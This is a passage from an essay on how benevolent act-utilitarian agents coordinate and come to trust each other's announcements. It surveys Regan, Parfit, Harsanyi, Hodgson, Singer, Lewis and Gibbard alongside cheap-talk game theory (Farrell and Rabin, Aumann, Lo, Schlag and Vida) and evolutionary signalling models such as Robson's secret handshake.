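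An adaptable theory therefore has to require something besides acts. Regan's theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also covers how agents decide. Each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best results possible, given how the non-co-operators behave. To do this, an agent has to be ready to co-operate, identify the others who are willing and able to, and find out how the rest will behave. The agent then works out the best plan for the co-operators and does its own part.

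If both agents satisfy this theory in Hi-Lo, they have correctly identified each other as co-operators and found the plan worth 20, so they can't both choose 2. If only A is willing to co-operate, A is in a group of one and should respond to B as an act-utilitarian would. Two selfish agents who both chose 1 through a misunderstanding would get 20, but Regan wouldn't count them as co-operating.

The hard part is identifying the other co-operators, since B counts as one only if B correctly identifies the co-operators, including A. In Regan's solution, each agent begins by treating everyone as a possible co-operator. The agent then removes anyone who is unwilling or has made a mistake, works out a new plan for those who are left, and checks again. The agents stop when they find no more mistakes and see that the others are stopping too. Regan admits that the theory can't fully explain how they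 all stop at the same point. In practice, he recommends a much simpler version, in which people judge roughly how many others are willing to help and act on the best plan for that number.

Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, thought that for any one agent in a given situation, the same acts fit both co-operative utilitarianism and act-utilitarianism. The theories differ in what agents must believe about each other. Sobel suggested that agents might come to hold true beliefs that match by guessing correctly, hearing it from "a little bird", or telling each other what they intend.

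### Parfit's reply

In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) proposed replacing Regan's theory with a single extra claim. An individual acts rightly by producing the best outcome they could produce, and a group by producing the best outcome its members could produce together. If A and B both choose 2, each acts rightly, but together they act wrongly. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, since people who are each weak may be strong together. According to Sobel, Earl Conee had made a similar suggestion in a 1983 review of Regan's book.

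Parfit's claim concerns which acts would be right if the agents knew all the relevant facts, so it doesn't show how A can get B to choose 1. To address that, he considered what agents should do given their evidence. He argued that each should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, because a unique best outcome stands out. He denied that this was circular and compared it to a case where two people must both call heads or both call tails. Each can predict that the other will call heads before either has any other reason to do so.

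The outcome that stands out isn't always the best. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers save nine people if they both choose A, ten if they both choose B, ten if they both choose C, and none if their choices differ. Nothing distinguishes B from C. If they each picked one of those two at random, they would match half the time and save five people on average, so they should both choose A.

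Gold and Colman object that people don't have a reason to do their part in an outcome just because it stands out. But a benevolent agent does have a reason if experience shows that people usually choose what stands out. This reason depends on evidence about how people behave, which can be misleading or absent. Parfit accepted that agents could fail if a different act stood out to each of them, or if a credible joker had told them both to expect the worse choice.

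### Harsanyi's voters

Harsanyi's solution was rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rule that would do the most good if every rational and morally motivated person followed it. He illustrated it with a vote in which 1,000 people favour a valuable measure, 800 opponents are expected to vote against it, and voting is a minor inconvenience. An act-utilitarian supporter will vote only if their vote is likely to be decisive, which requires exactly 800 of the other supporters to vote. Since this is very unlikely, most supporters stay at home and the measure fails.

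Rule utilitarians compare the outcome when every supporter votes to the outcome when none does, so they all vote and the measure passes. If the rule can involve chance, they can do slightly better by each voting with a probability of 85 per cent. This would spare about 150 people the trip and leave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeat.

The result depends on how many supporters follow the rule. If only 700 are rule utilitarians and the other 300 stay at home, the measure will fail whatever the 700 do, so they should stay at home too. Harsanyi distinguished flexible agents, who follow the theory, from rigid agents, who behave as they would anyway. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, replied that Harsanyi hadn't explained how flexible agents would recognise each other. Knowing that someone is sensible and benevolent isn't enough, because that person might be an act-utilitarian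 or follow a religious code. The instruction becomes "find out who else is following this instruction, and join them", which refers to itself and leads back to the checking procedure in Regan's book.

Neither theory includes a binding commitment, since Harsanyi's voters can stay at home and Regan's co-operators can back out without penalty. But each relies on something a commitment could provide. Harsanyi's voters stick to a rule without reconsidering whether their own vote will be decisive, much as if they had bound themselves in advance. Regan's co-operators need to know who is ready to take part, and an observable commitment would show them. Either theory can therefore replace commitment only among agents who already know who follows it.

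### How people do without talking

Ordinary people often reach the better equilibrium without a theory of how to do it. Gold and Colman cite experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which nearly all players of Hi-Lo chose the better option. We can't tell from these results how the players reasoned, because team reasoning, Gauthier's principle and the coin-toss assumption all lead to the same choice. People choose the better option less reliably in some other two-player games, such as the laboratory game described earlier, even though its better equilibrium was also risk-dominant.

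People also coordinate well when the payoffs give them no guidance. When Schelling asked people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three-quarters of the time, compared with half if each had tossed a coin. Schelling's sample was informal, but Sugden reports that later controlled experiments with money at stake confirmed the findings.

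An option may stand out only because people are trying to coordinate. Regan imagines asking baseball fans to pick the same player from Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax. He expects them to choose Koufax, the only pitcher, but sees no reason to think Koufax would be the most popular choice if the fans weren't trying to match each other.

### Two agents and two doors

Reasoning alone cannot guarantee the best equilibrium when agents have to do different things and nothing distinguishes them. Suppose two agents must leave a room by different doors. They have the same information, follow the same rule, and have no names, positions or past choices that they could use to decide who goes left. If the rule picks one door, they both go through it. If the rule makes each agent go left independently with probability p, they take different doors with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most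 one half, reached when each tosses a fair coin.

Regan gives a milder version of the problem. Two agents get 4 if exactly one of them pushes a button, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If they can't tell who should push, their best plan is for each to push with a probability of 80 per cent, which is worth 3.2 on average. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart recommended this kind of randomising to act-utilitarians. But if one agent randomises like this, the other expects 3.2 whether it pushes or not. Act-utilitarianism then gives the second agent no reason to randomise too, even though the plan depends on both doing so.

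At the doors, even random messages would help. Suppose each agent tosses a coin and calls out "left" or "right" at the same moment as the other. If the calls differ, each takes the door they named. If the calls match, they try again. The chance that they match in all of r rounds is (1/2)^r, and the agents then choose doors at random, which fails half the time. Their chance of success is therefore

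1 − (1/2)^(r+1),

which is 75 per cent after one round, about 94 per cent after three and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. The calls bind neither agent, and because they are random they reveal nothing about what either agent had planned to do. They help by creating a difference that both agents can hear and use to decide who goes left.

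## Why would benevolent agents believe each other's announcements?

The agents at the two doors benefited from calling out, even though their calls revealed nothing about what either had planned. But Whiff's call to Poof, "I am going to push", helps only if Poof treats it as evidence that Whiff will push, and it is not obvious why Poof should. Whiff will push only if pushing does the most good, which depends on what Poof does, and Poof is waiting to find out what Whiff will do.

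David Hodgson, who first noticed what was odd about Hi-Lo, used this difficulty to argue against act-utilitarianism in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He claimed that people who applied the act-utilitarian principle correctly would probably do less good than people who followed more specific moral rules, because they would lose the benefits of truth-telling and promising.

### Hodgson's circle

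The argument in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* assumes that everyone is a perfectly rational act-utilitarian and that everyone knows this.

1. Truth-telling and promising are valuable because they let people share information and make firm plans.
2. They have this value only if people expect each other to tell the truth and keep promises.
3. An act-utilitarian tells the truth or keeps a promise only when that has the best consequences.
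4. It has the best consequences only if the listener expects it. Keeping a promise to meet someone does no good if the other person isn't going to turn up.
5. The listener knows this, and so will expect the truth only with some reason to think that the speaker believes the listener expects it.
6. Before either of them has formed an expectation, neither has such a reason. The listener therefore doesn't come to expect the truth, and the speaker has no reason to tell it.

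Pruss (2022) gives a recent version of the argument, in which Alice and Bob each raise a hand and both do well if they raise the same one. Alice promises to raise her right hand. If she thinks Bob expects her to keep the promise, she should keep it, because Bob will then raise his right hand too. But Bob knows that Alice has no respect for promises as such, so he has no reason to expect her to keep this one. Pruss first describes Alice and Bob as egoists who know each other's tendencies, then adds that it would make no difference if they were utilitarians, since each always gets the same outcome as the other.

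Even if Hodgson is right, act-utilitarianism might still be true. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, his argument would show only that people shouldn't always live by it. But the practical loss would be serious for benevolent agents in a worse equilibrium, because they could not use the easiest way out, which is to announce what they will do.

### Singer's traveller

Peter Singer replied in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972). His most interesting point is that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many, which gives truth an initial advantage over lying.

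Suppose a traveller asks which of four buses goes to the station, and is as likely to believe the answer as to disbelieve it. If the speaker names the right bus, the traveller has a 1 in 2 chance of taking it. If the speaker names a wrong one, the chance falls to 1 in 6, because the traveller must disbelieve the answer and then guess correctly among the other three. A benevolent speaker should therefore tell the truth. The traveller can work this out, and so has a reason to believe the answer.

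The argument doesn't depend on even odds. If there are k possible answers and the traveller believes the speaker, and so takes the bus they name, with probability p, telling the truth is better whenever p is above 1/k. A traveller who ignored the speaker and picked a bus at random would take the named one with probability 1/k. Even a slight tendency to go along with what people say therefore gives the speaker a reason to be truthful.

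This head start disappears when a question has only two answers, such as "Is there a late train out of the city on Monday evenings?" If the listener is as likely to assume the opposite of an answer as to believe it, a lie is as useful as the truth. Singer suggested rephrasing such questions to allow more answers. MIT OpenCourseWare replies that the extra answers may make no practical difference. A traveller could ask whether there is a late train and the moon is made of cheese, but would act only on the part about the train. Whiff's announcement also has only two options, that Whiff will push or that Whiff won't. If Poof is even slightly more inclined to believe Whiff than to assume the opposite, Whiff should tell the truth, but Singer's argument doesn't explain where that inclination comes from.

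Singer also proposed treating a promise as a kind of prediction. On this view, an act-utilitarian who promises to do something is predicting that they will do it, because they expect it to be the best thing to do and know the listener will now rely on it. One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that such a promise is less useful than an ordinary one, because the speaker may change plans if something better comes up.

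That is a real loss when people have competing aims. It matters less to Whiff and Poof, because Poof would also want Whiff to change plans if that did more good, so long as Poof found out in time. Mackie made a similar point in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, promising would have only a limited role among act-utilitarians, because it normally serves to help people with different purposes reach a compromise.

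Finally, Singer argued that act-utilitarians would tell the truth and keep promises to support a useful practice. Hodgson, who had anticipated this argument, accepted that act-utilitarianism might justify forming habits of doing so, but said that people who formed them would have to stop applying the theory to the acts in question, and so would partly give it up. Supporting the practice may also be a weak reason in any particular case, since one broken promise does little to undermine it.

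### Lewis and Gibbard on experience

David Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). In the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis says that Hodgson tacitly allows his utilitarians only the premises he states in describing the example. Hodgson describes them as rational, knowledgeable and benevolent, but they could know other things too. Poof might know that people usually do what they announce they will do.

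This extra premise is consistent with everything Hodgson assumes. If Poof believes announcements, a truthful announcement does the most good, so an act-utilitarian will make one, and Poof is right to believe it. Lewis therefore shows that act-utilitarians can trust each other without being irrational or giving up their theory, but not that they must.

Allan Gibbard worked on the same problem in a 1971 dissertation and in *Act-Utilitarian Agreements* (1978). One of his examples is an agreement to play tennis. If the payoffs are the same as for Whiff and Poof, with going to the court in place of pushing, a player should go if the other is more than 3/8 likely to go. If agreeing to play raises each player's confidence above that level, each should keep the agreement, even if there is no separate duty to keep promises.

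This explains how an agreement can give act-utilitarians a reason to act, as long as it changes what they expect. Gibbard and Lewis both traced those expectations to experience. A first success could happen by chance and then give people a reason to expect another. Lewis thought this reason is stronger the more closely a new problem resembles the old one.

In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that Gibbard and Lewis assume what they need to prove. In the tennis example, each player already gives some weight to the possibility that the other will keep the agreement. Hodgson asked whether act-utilitarians could ever come to expect this. According to Piper, an answer would have to show that act-utilitarians could establish truth-telling and promising by utilitarian reasoning alone.

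The political philosopher John Rawls suggested to Piper that people might remember rules such as "keep your promises" from an earlier society that was not yet fully utilitarian. Piper replies that if they had to agree publicly to keep those rules, they would first need to be able to make agreements.

Piper is right that the act-utilitarian principle cannot produce trust by itself. Regan found the same gap when he showed that the principle permits both pushing and not pushing. But Piper's claim that no precedent could ever arise seems too strong. If truth and falsehood start out equally good, speakers will still say something, and some of it will be true. A listener who learns from a lucky run of true statements will begin to lean towards belief, and by Singer's argument, even a slight lean gives later speakers a reason to be truthful.

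### Can a listener's expectations change?

Regan finds a hidden assumption in Hodgson's parallel argument about punishment. Rex, an act-utilitarian ruler, punishes offenders only to deter later offences. Suppose everyone knows how many opportunities for crime there will be. Punishing someone after the last one would deter nobody, so Rex won't do it, and potential offenders know this. Punishing someone after the second-last opportunity would also deter nobody, because people would still expect a crime at the last one to go unpunished. Repeating this reasoning, one can conclude that Rex will never punish anyone.

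Each step assumes that people who have just watched Rex punish someone will remain certain that he won't punish the next offender. If nothing could change their minds, punishment would be pointless, and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. But the argument fails if their expectations respond to what they see. Regan thinks Hodgson overlooked this because he treated people's knowledge that Rex is an act-utilitarian as a belief that no evidence could change.

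The same reply applies to announcements. Poof may begin with no view about whether Whiff's statements are reliable, but can form one by comparing them with what Whiff does. Regan considers coordination among act-utilitarians the easiest of Hodgson's problems, because they already share a goal. It is harder for them to convince distrustful people who follow ordinary morality, or to make criminals take their threats seriously. His argument shows that act-utilitarians can influence expectations, but not that they will settle on the best ones.

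### Two tests for a message

Experience can give Poof a reason to trust announcements in general, but Poof may still wonder whether this speaker has a motive to mislead. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message about what the speaker plans to do.

A message about the speaker's plans is self-committing if the speaker would want to do what it says once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, so a speaker with different plans would have no reason to send it.

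In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are leaving work in separate cars. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse diner by the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the diner. If they don't meet, anyone at the diner gets −2 and anyone at a good restaurant gets 0.

Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. This makes her message self-committing. The message is also self-signalling, because she would not want to send him to Eatery 2 if she were going somewhere else. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her.

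"I'm off to the diner" also passes both tests. Roberto can use the tests to decide whether to believe Susan, but Susan must choose to announce something worth doing. She has no reason to name the diner, since she would rather have 3 than 1.

Farrell and Rabin point out that in a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The speaker would do better by defecting even if the listener believed the message, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

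### Aumann's stag hunt

A message can also pass the first test but fail the second, as in Robert Aumann's example, which Farrell and Rabin present as a choice between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is risky because catching one takes two hunters, while hunting rabbits is safe. The payoffs are below, with the speaker's listed first.

| | Listener takes the risk | Listener plays safe |
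|---|---|---|
| Speaker takes the risk | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Speaker plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose both players are selfish and the speaker says, "I will take the risk." This announcement is self-committing because, if the listener believes it and takes the risk, the speaker gets 9 by taking the risk too and only 8 by playing safe.

But a speaker who intends to play safe also wants the listener to take the risk, because the speaker then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of speaker would therefore make the same announcement, so Aumann concluded that it gives the listener no information. If p is the probability that the speaker will take the risk, the listener's expected payoff is 9p from taking it and 8p + 7(1 − p) from playing safe. Taking the risk is better only if p is above 7/8, and hearing the announcement does not raise p.

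But a selfish speaker who expects to persuade the listener would do better to take the risk too, since 9 is more than 8. Lying helps only a speaker who has already decided to play safe, perhaps after doubting that the listener would believe the announcement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

They compare it with a firm that invites a rival to restrict output so that both can charge more. The invitation isn't self-signalling, because the firm would benefit from its rival's restraint whether or not it cut its own output. Competition law discourages such talk anyway, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support this caution. (Experimenters have also tested Aumann's conjecture in stag hunts.)

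### How much altruism removes the motive to mislead?

Now suppose the speaker gives the listener's payoff an altruism weight of w. A speaker who intends to play safe values the outcome at 8 if the listener takes the risk, since the listener gets 0. If the listener also plays safe, the speaker values the outcome at 7 + 7w. The speaker therefore wants the listener to take the risk only if

8 > 7 + 7w,

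which means that w must be below 1/7. Misleading the listener gains the speaker 1 and costs the listener 7, so the motive disappears once the speaker counts the listener's loss at one-seventh of its value or more. At exactly 1/7 the speaker is indifferent, and above that level the message is self-signalling.

Altruism also makes the listener more willing to take the risk. If each player puts weight w on the other's payoff, taking the risk is better when the other player will take it with probability above (7 − w)/(8 + 8w).

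| Altruism weight of both players | Does a speaker who plans to play safe gain by misleading? | Confidence needed to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 7/8 (88 per cent) |
| 1/7 | No | 3/4 (75 per cent) |
| 1/2 | No | 13/24 (54 per cent) |
| 3/5 | No | 1/2 (50 per cent) |
| 1 | No | 3/8 (38 per cent) |

The motive to mislead disappears above a weight of 1/7, but taking the risk becomes the better choice at even odds only above 3/5. Between these weights, two players who know nothing about each other's plans should both play safe, but each can believe the other's announcement and take the risk after hearing it. Talk is especially useful in this range because the players are altruistic enough to be honest but not to take the risk without reassurance.

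Fully benevolent players each care about the total payoff, which is 18 if both take the risk, 14 if both play safe and 8 if only one takes the risk. Subtracting 8 from each total gives 10, 6 and 0, the payoffs for Whiff and Poof. Aumann's game therefore becomes Regan's game, and Aumann's reason for ignoring the announcement no longer applies.

### Why a benevolent speaker doesn't mislead

The same is true of every common-payoff game with one speaker and one listener. Let u(a, b) be the shared payoff when the speaker does a and the listener does b, and suppose the speaker intends to do a.

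If the listener knows that the speaker will do a, the listener will choose the b that makes u(a, b) as large as possible. A misled listener will choose an action that is equally good or worse. The speaker therefore never gains from misleading the listener about what the speaker intends to do.

For example, if Whiff has decided not to push, telling Poof the truth leads to an outcome worth 6, while persuading Poof that Whiff will push leads to one worth 0.

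The proof assumes that the listener understands the payoffs and that beliefs matter only because they affect actions. When a belief is pleasant in itself, a benevolent speaker can have a reason to lie. In response to Singer's claim that a perfect act-utilitarian would hardly ever have a reason to lie, MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of telling someone, "You look lovely in that hat."

The result also doesn't extend to several listeners, because they have to predict each other as well as the speaker. Suppose the ten-agent project needs only nine participants but is still worth 100, and anyone who stays out still produces 1. One agent intends to stay out, and each of the other nine thinks the remaining eight will each join independently with probability 1/2.

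If the first agent admits to staying out, each listener can make a difference only if all eight other listeners join. That has a 1 in 256 chance, so joining is worth about 0.4, nobody joins, and the total is 10. If the first agent falsely promises to join and the others believe it, each listener makes a difference if exactly seven of the other eight listeners join. That has a 1 in 32 chance, so joining is worth about 3.1, all nine join, and the total is 101.

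A benevolent speaker could therefore have a good reason to lie to a group, and listeners who realised this would have a reason to doubt the promise. The speaker could instead say honestly, "I am staying out, so the rest of you all need to join." This would work only if it made each listener more than about 56 per cent confident that each of the others would join.

### When every speaker wants the same response

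*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models conflict in which speakers' interests don't change with their plans. Members of two groups meet in pairs, and each chooses whether to fight. Normal members prefer peace if they are confident enough that it will be mutual, but some groups are bad and always fight. Before they choose, one member of each pair can send the other a private message.

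A peaceful sender wants the receiver to stay peaceful. So does a sender who plans to fight, because attacking a peaceful opponent is more profitable than fighting one who fights back. If a free message made receivers more likely to stay peaceful, all senders would use it, and receivers would learn nothing from it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove that free messages are uninformative in every stationary equilibrium of their model, where strategies stay the same over time. They also consider attaching a small cost to the reassuring message, highest for bad senders, but the message is then no longer cheap talk.

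The motive to mislead is the same as in Aumann's game. In this model, when one player attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gains g and the victim loses ℓ, compared with both fighting. A sender who planned to fight would stop wanting to mislead the receiver once the sender's altruism weight reached g/ℓ. In Aumann's game this threshold is 1/7, because the gain is 1 and the loss is 7.

Benevolent speakers can inform each other because the response each one wants depends on what it plans to do. Whiff wants Poof to push if Whiff plans to push, and to hold back otherwise.

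The listener still needs some assurance that the speaker is benevolent. Suppose a fully benevolent listener in Aumann's game hears "I will take the risk" from someone who might be a selfish player planning to play safe. The listener should take the risk if more than 3 in 8 people who say this are sincere. A selfish listener would need more than 7 in 8 to be sincere.

### Why the words mean anything

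A speaker with no reason to mislead can still be misunderstood. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, and an employer who both want her to get a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. Sally therefore has no reason to lie. She could say "my ability is high" or "my ability is low", but "swordfish" and "sauerkraut", or even the opposite of the truth, would work equally well if the employer knew how to interpret them. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the employer ignores everything Sally says and she might as well talk at random.

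Farrell and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people share a rich language and start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear. A listener may then reject a message because the speaker has a motive to lie, but not because the words are meaningless. This is reasonable for people who speak the same language, but it takes for granted the shared expectations that Hodgson asked about.

In his later work on language, Lewis argues that conventions of truthfulness and trust fix what words mean, and Berstler adopts this view in *What's the Good of Language?* If that is right, Hodgson's utilitarians couldn't share a language without already having some history of telling each other the truth, and that history would give them the extra premise that Lewis said Hodgson had left out. Piper concludes, less hopefully, that if language itself depends on expectations that act-utilitarians cannot establish,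 it is unclear whether a society of them could communicate at all.

The problem of the two doors shows how benevolent agents might begin to believe each other's announcements. Suppose one agent holds up a red or a blue card before choosing a door, using a different colour for each door, but the two have never agreed which colour means left. In the first round the other agent learns nothing from the card, so they take different doors only half the time. But the second agent sees which door the first one took after holding up red. If both treat this as a precedent, they can use the cards to coordinate from the second round onwards, although nothing in act-utilitarianism requires them to do so.

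## Does game theory show that talk leads to the best equilibrium?

The cards helped the agents at the two doors only because both agents treated the first round as a precedent. If the second agent had ignored the cards, the first would have had no reason to use them consistently, so the cards would have stayed meaningless. The same problem arises in every game with free messages.

Suppose Whiff can say "I will push" or "I won't push" before the two agents act. In one equilibrium, Whiff picks a statement at random, Poof ignores it, and neither pushes. Poof is right to ignore the statement, because it carries no information about what Whiff will do. Whiff can't gain by changing the statement, because Poof ignores it, or by pushing, because Poof won't push. This is a babbling equilibrium, like the one between Sally and the employer, and it is worth 6.

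As Lo notes in *Language and Coordination Games*, every equilibrium outcome of a game without talk is also the outcome of a babbling equilibrium once the players can talk. Free messages can add equilibrium outcomes but never remove them. Proving that benevolent agents who talk will get 10 therefore requires a further assumption. Theorists have made assumptions about how people use language, about honesty, and about how behaviour spreads.

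### Taking words at face value

Farrell and Rabin assume it is common knowledge that listeners believe any message that is both self-committing and self-signalling. This assumption guarantees that Susan and Roberto eat together at a good restaurant. By the same reasoning, Whiff can guarantee the outcome worth 10 by saying "I will push."

Talking can also lead to a better outcome than relying on a Schelling point. If the diner by the station stands out, Susan and Roberto might both go there without talking and get only 1 each. Farrell and Rabin were surprised that game theorists had paid so much attention to coordination without words, since people facing such problems can usually talk.

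If both players speak at once, their announcements may conflict. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping aside in the same direction. Whiff and Poof avoid this problem because both would announce the same action. When several outcomes are equally good, as with the two doors, the players may need more rounds of talk.

Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, shows that if players talk for long enough and reach an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in their least favourite efficient equilibrium. An equilibrium is efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. This may be a weak guarantee for players who want different things. In a common-payoff game, however, every efficient equilibrium gives the highest equilibrium payoff, so the players are sure to get it.

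### What if the listener might not be listening?

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, makes the weaker assumption that the listener may follow a message or ignore it but never does the opposite of what it recommends. If we apply this to Whiff and Poof, Poof has three possible strategies and Whiff has four.

| | Poof always pushes | Poof never pushes | Poof takes Whiff's word |
|---|---|---|---|
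| Whiff says "I will push" and pushes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Whiff says "I will push" and doesn't | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Whiff says "I won't push" and pushes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Whiff says "I won't push" and doesn't | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Lo also assumes that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. The argument then has three steps.

1. Lying is weakly dominated. Whatever Whiff plans to do, telling the truth is just as good if Poof isn't listening and better if Poof is.
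2. Once Poof knows that Whiff won't lie, ignoring Whiff is also weakly dominated. Taking Whiff's word gives 10 if Whiff pushes and 6 if Whiff doesn't. Always pushing gives 10 or 0, and never pushing gives 0 or 6.
3. Whiff now knows that Poof will listen, and can choose between 10 and 6.

The babbling equilibrium still exists in this game, since a lie does no harm if Poof is certain to ignore it. The argument rules it out with the assumption that Whiff thinks Poof might be listening. The assumption is mild, but equilibrium does not require it.

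The first step fails in Aumann's stag hunt if the players are selfish, because a speaker who plans to play safe has a motive to mislead. Lo shows this with an investment game that has the same structure.

An altruism weight above 1/7 removes that motive, so all three steps then work and both players end up taking the risk.

The published version of the paper, *Language and coordination games* (Lo, 2021), shows more generally that if a game meets a self-signalling condition, the speaker always gets their Stackelberg payoff, which is what they could get by acting first in full view of the listener. For Whiff this is 10, the same as from taping the button down.

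### A game with three actions

In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) let the speaker explain what else they might have said. For example, Whiff might say, "I'm about to tell you whether I will push," and then, "I will." Schlag and Vida call the set of possible statements a language, and they call a language credible if each of its statements could be true in some equilibrium. They assume listeners believe any statement from a credible language.

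Whiff's statements about whether Whiff will push are credible because there is one equilibrium in which Whiff pushes and another in which Whiff doesn't. Whiff can therefore count on a payoff of 10, even without speaking. If silence led to a payoff of 6, Whiff would speak, so Poof can infer from Whiff's silence that Whiff will push.

Schlag and Vida's result covers every common-payoff game with two players and two actions each. It also covers Aumann's stag hunt with selfish players, where Lo's argument fails. In Schlag and Vida's model, the listener believes "I will take the risk" because a speaker who expects to be believed will want to take it. Lo allows for a speaker who doubts that the listener will respond and has therefore decided to play safe.

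Even with a common payoff, Schlag and Vida's result can fail when there are more actions. In the following game, the speaker chooses a row and the listener chooses a column.

| | L | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| M | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 3 |

The best equilibrium is T and L, worth 5. In the two others, the players randomise and get only about 0.7 on average. The speaker chooses T with probability 2/7 in one and 4/15 in the other.

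The speaker therefore chooses T at least some of the time in every equilibrium, so "I won't choose T" is never true in equilibrium. Any language that distinguishes between the speaker's actions must include at least one statement that rules out T, so no such language is credible. The speaker can't say anything informative that the listener is bound to believe, and all three equilibria survive.

This standard of credibility seems too demanding for benevolent agents. A speaker who says "I will choose T" has nothing to gain by lying. If she planned to choose M, she would want the listener to know it and choose R. If she planned to choose B, she would want the listener to choose L, and telling the truth would achieve that because L is the listener's best reply to B.

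Schlag and Vida find that the speaker can solve the problem by acting first, out of the listener's sight, and then reporting the action. In a common-payoff game, the speaker always wants the listener to respond to the action actually taken, so a true report is credible whichever action it was. The speaker chooses T, says so, and gets 5. This works in every common-payoff game in which no two outcomes have the same value. Timing has the opposite effect with selfish players in Aumann's game, where talk leads to the better equilibrium if it is about plans but not if it is about past actions, because a speaker who has already played safe would always claim to have taken the risk.

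### The secret handshake

These arguments assume that listeners already take words seriously. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether this could develop on its own. Suppose members of a large population meet in pairs, each pair faces the same choice as Whiff and Poof, and nobody pushes, so every pair gets 6.

A few newcomers raise a hand before choosing, which nobody else does. They push only if the other agent raises a hand too. When a newcomer meets an ordinary member, neither pushes and each gets 6. When two newcomers meet, both push and each gets 10. If newcomers make up a share x of the population, they get 6 + 4x on average, while ordinary members still get 6. If agents tend to copy whatever works better, the newcomers' habit will spread until everyone pushes.

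Arthur Robson proposed this mechanism in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) and called it the secret handshake. He showed that it can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents who behave differently can't displace it once it is common. The newcomers don't have to persuade anyone or take a risk, because they push only with agents who give the signal.

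The handshake fails if ordinary members already use the signal. Suppose they raise a hand at random half the time and still never push. Newcomers will push when they meet an ordinary member who raises a hand, and get 0. So they average only 3 against ordinary members, who get 6 from each other. Newcomers do better than ordinary members only if they already make up more than 30 per cent of the population.

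This barrier is lower when ordinary members use the signal less often. Newcomers need to be about 12 per cent of the population if ordinary members use it a tenth of the time, and about 1.5 per cent if they use it a hundredth of the time. In this example, raising a hand makes no difference to ordinary members, so nothing keeps the signal in use. The habit could die out by chance, and the handshake would then work.

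Ordinary members might also react badly to an unfamiliar signal. If they pushed with probability 3/8 whenever they saw a raised hand, a newcomer would average only 3.75 against them, whether or not the newcomer pushed. Robson assumed that ordinary members would not react at all. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, allow for such reactions but argue that they may not last. While nobody uses the signal, agents who would react badly to it do no better or worse than anyone else, so their number can fall by chance far enough for newcomers to spread.

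### A slight preference for honesty

The handshake works only if there is an unused signal, and Demichelis and Weibull show how a slight preference for honesty can guarantee one. Their agents care first about the payoff and prefer to tell the truth only when lying would gain them nothing. Both agents speak at the same time, and their messages include a precise one for each action, such as "I will push," and one that commits the speaker to nothing, such as "I promise nothing."

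This preference doesn't remove the worse equilibrium by itself, because both agents can say "I promise nothing" and then not push. It doesn't guarantee honesty either. Demichelis and Weibull imagine two friends who jokingly agree to meet at a bad restaurant, though both know they will go to a good one. Neither wants to drop the joke, because the other would then be confused and go to the bad one.

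But the preference does ensure that at least one message goes unused. If agents used all three messages in equilibrium, all three would have to yield the same payoff. "I promise nothing" is never a lie, so agents would send it rather than lie. Agents who said "I will push" would therefore always push, and agents who said "I won't push" never would. When one of each met, they would miscoordinate, and either could do better by switching actions, so the agents could not have been in equilibrium.

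Newcomers can therefore use the unused message to recognize each other. Demichelis and Weibull prove that only the best outcome is evolutionarily stable in symmetric two-player coordination games with a single best equilibrium. Their result covers Aumann's stag hunt, even if the players are selfish apart from their slight preference for honesty.

Heller (2014) objects in a comment, *Language, Meaning, and Games*, that this result depends on treating honesty only as a tie-breaker. If agents instead weigh a small aversion to lying against the payoff, worse outcomes can be stable. In Heller's example, each agent chooses A, B or C. Both get 3 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose C and 0 if their choices differ.

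Suppose there are four messages and each agent sends one at random. If the messages match, both choose C, and if they differ, both choose B. The agents get 1.75 on average, although 3 is available. Newcomers have no unused message to recognise each other by. Every message also stays in use, because if one became more common, its senders would match more often and so earn less. Heller shows that a small penalty for lying only slightly changes how often agents send each message.

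Heller adds that some tie-breakers unrelated to honesty would lead to the same result. For example, if agents slightly preferred the easier to pronounce of two messages, they would also leave one message unused. Demichelis and Weibull's proof therefore seems to depend mostly on the tie-breaking and little on honesty.

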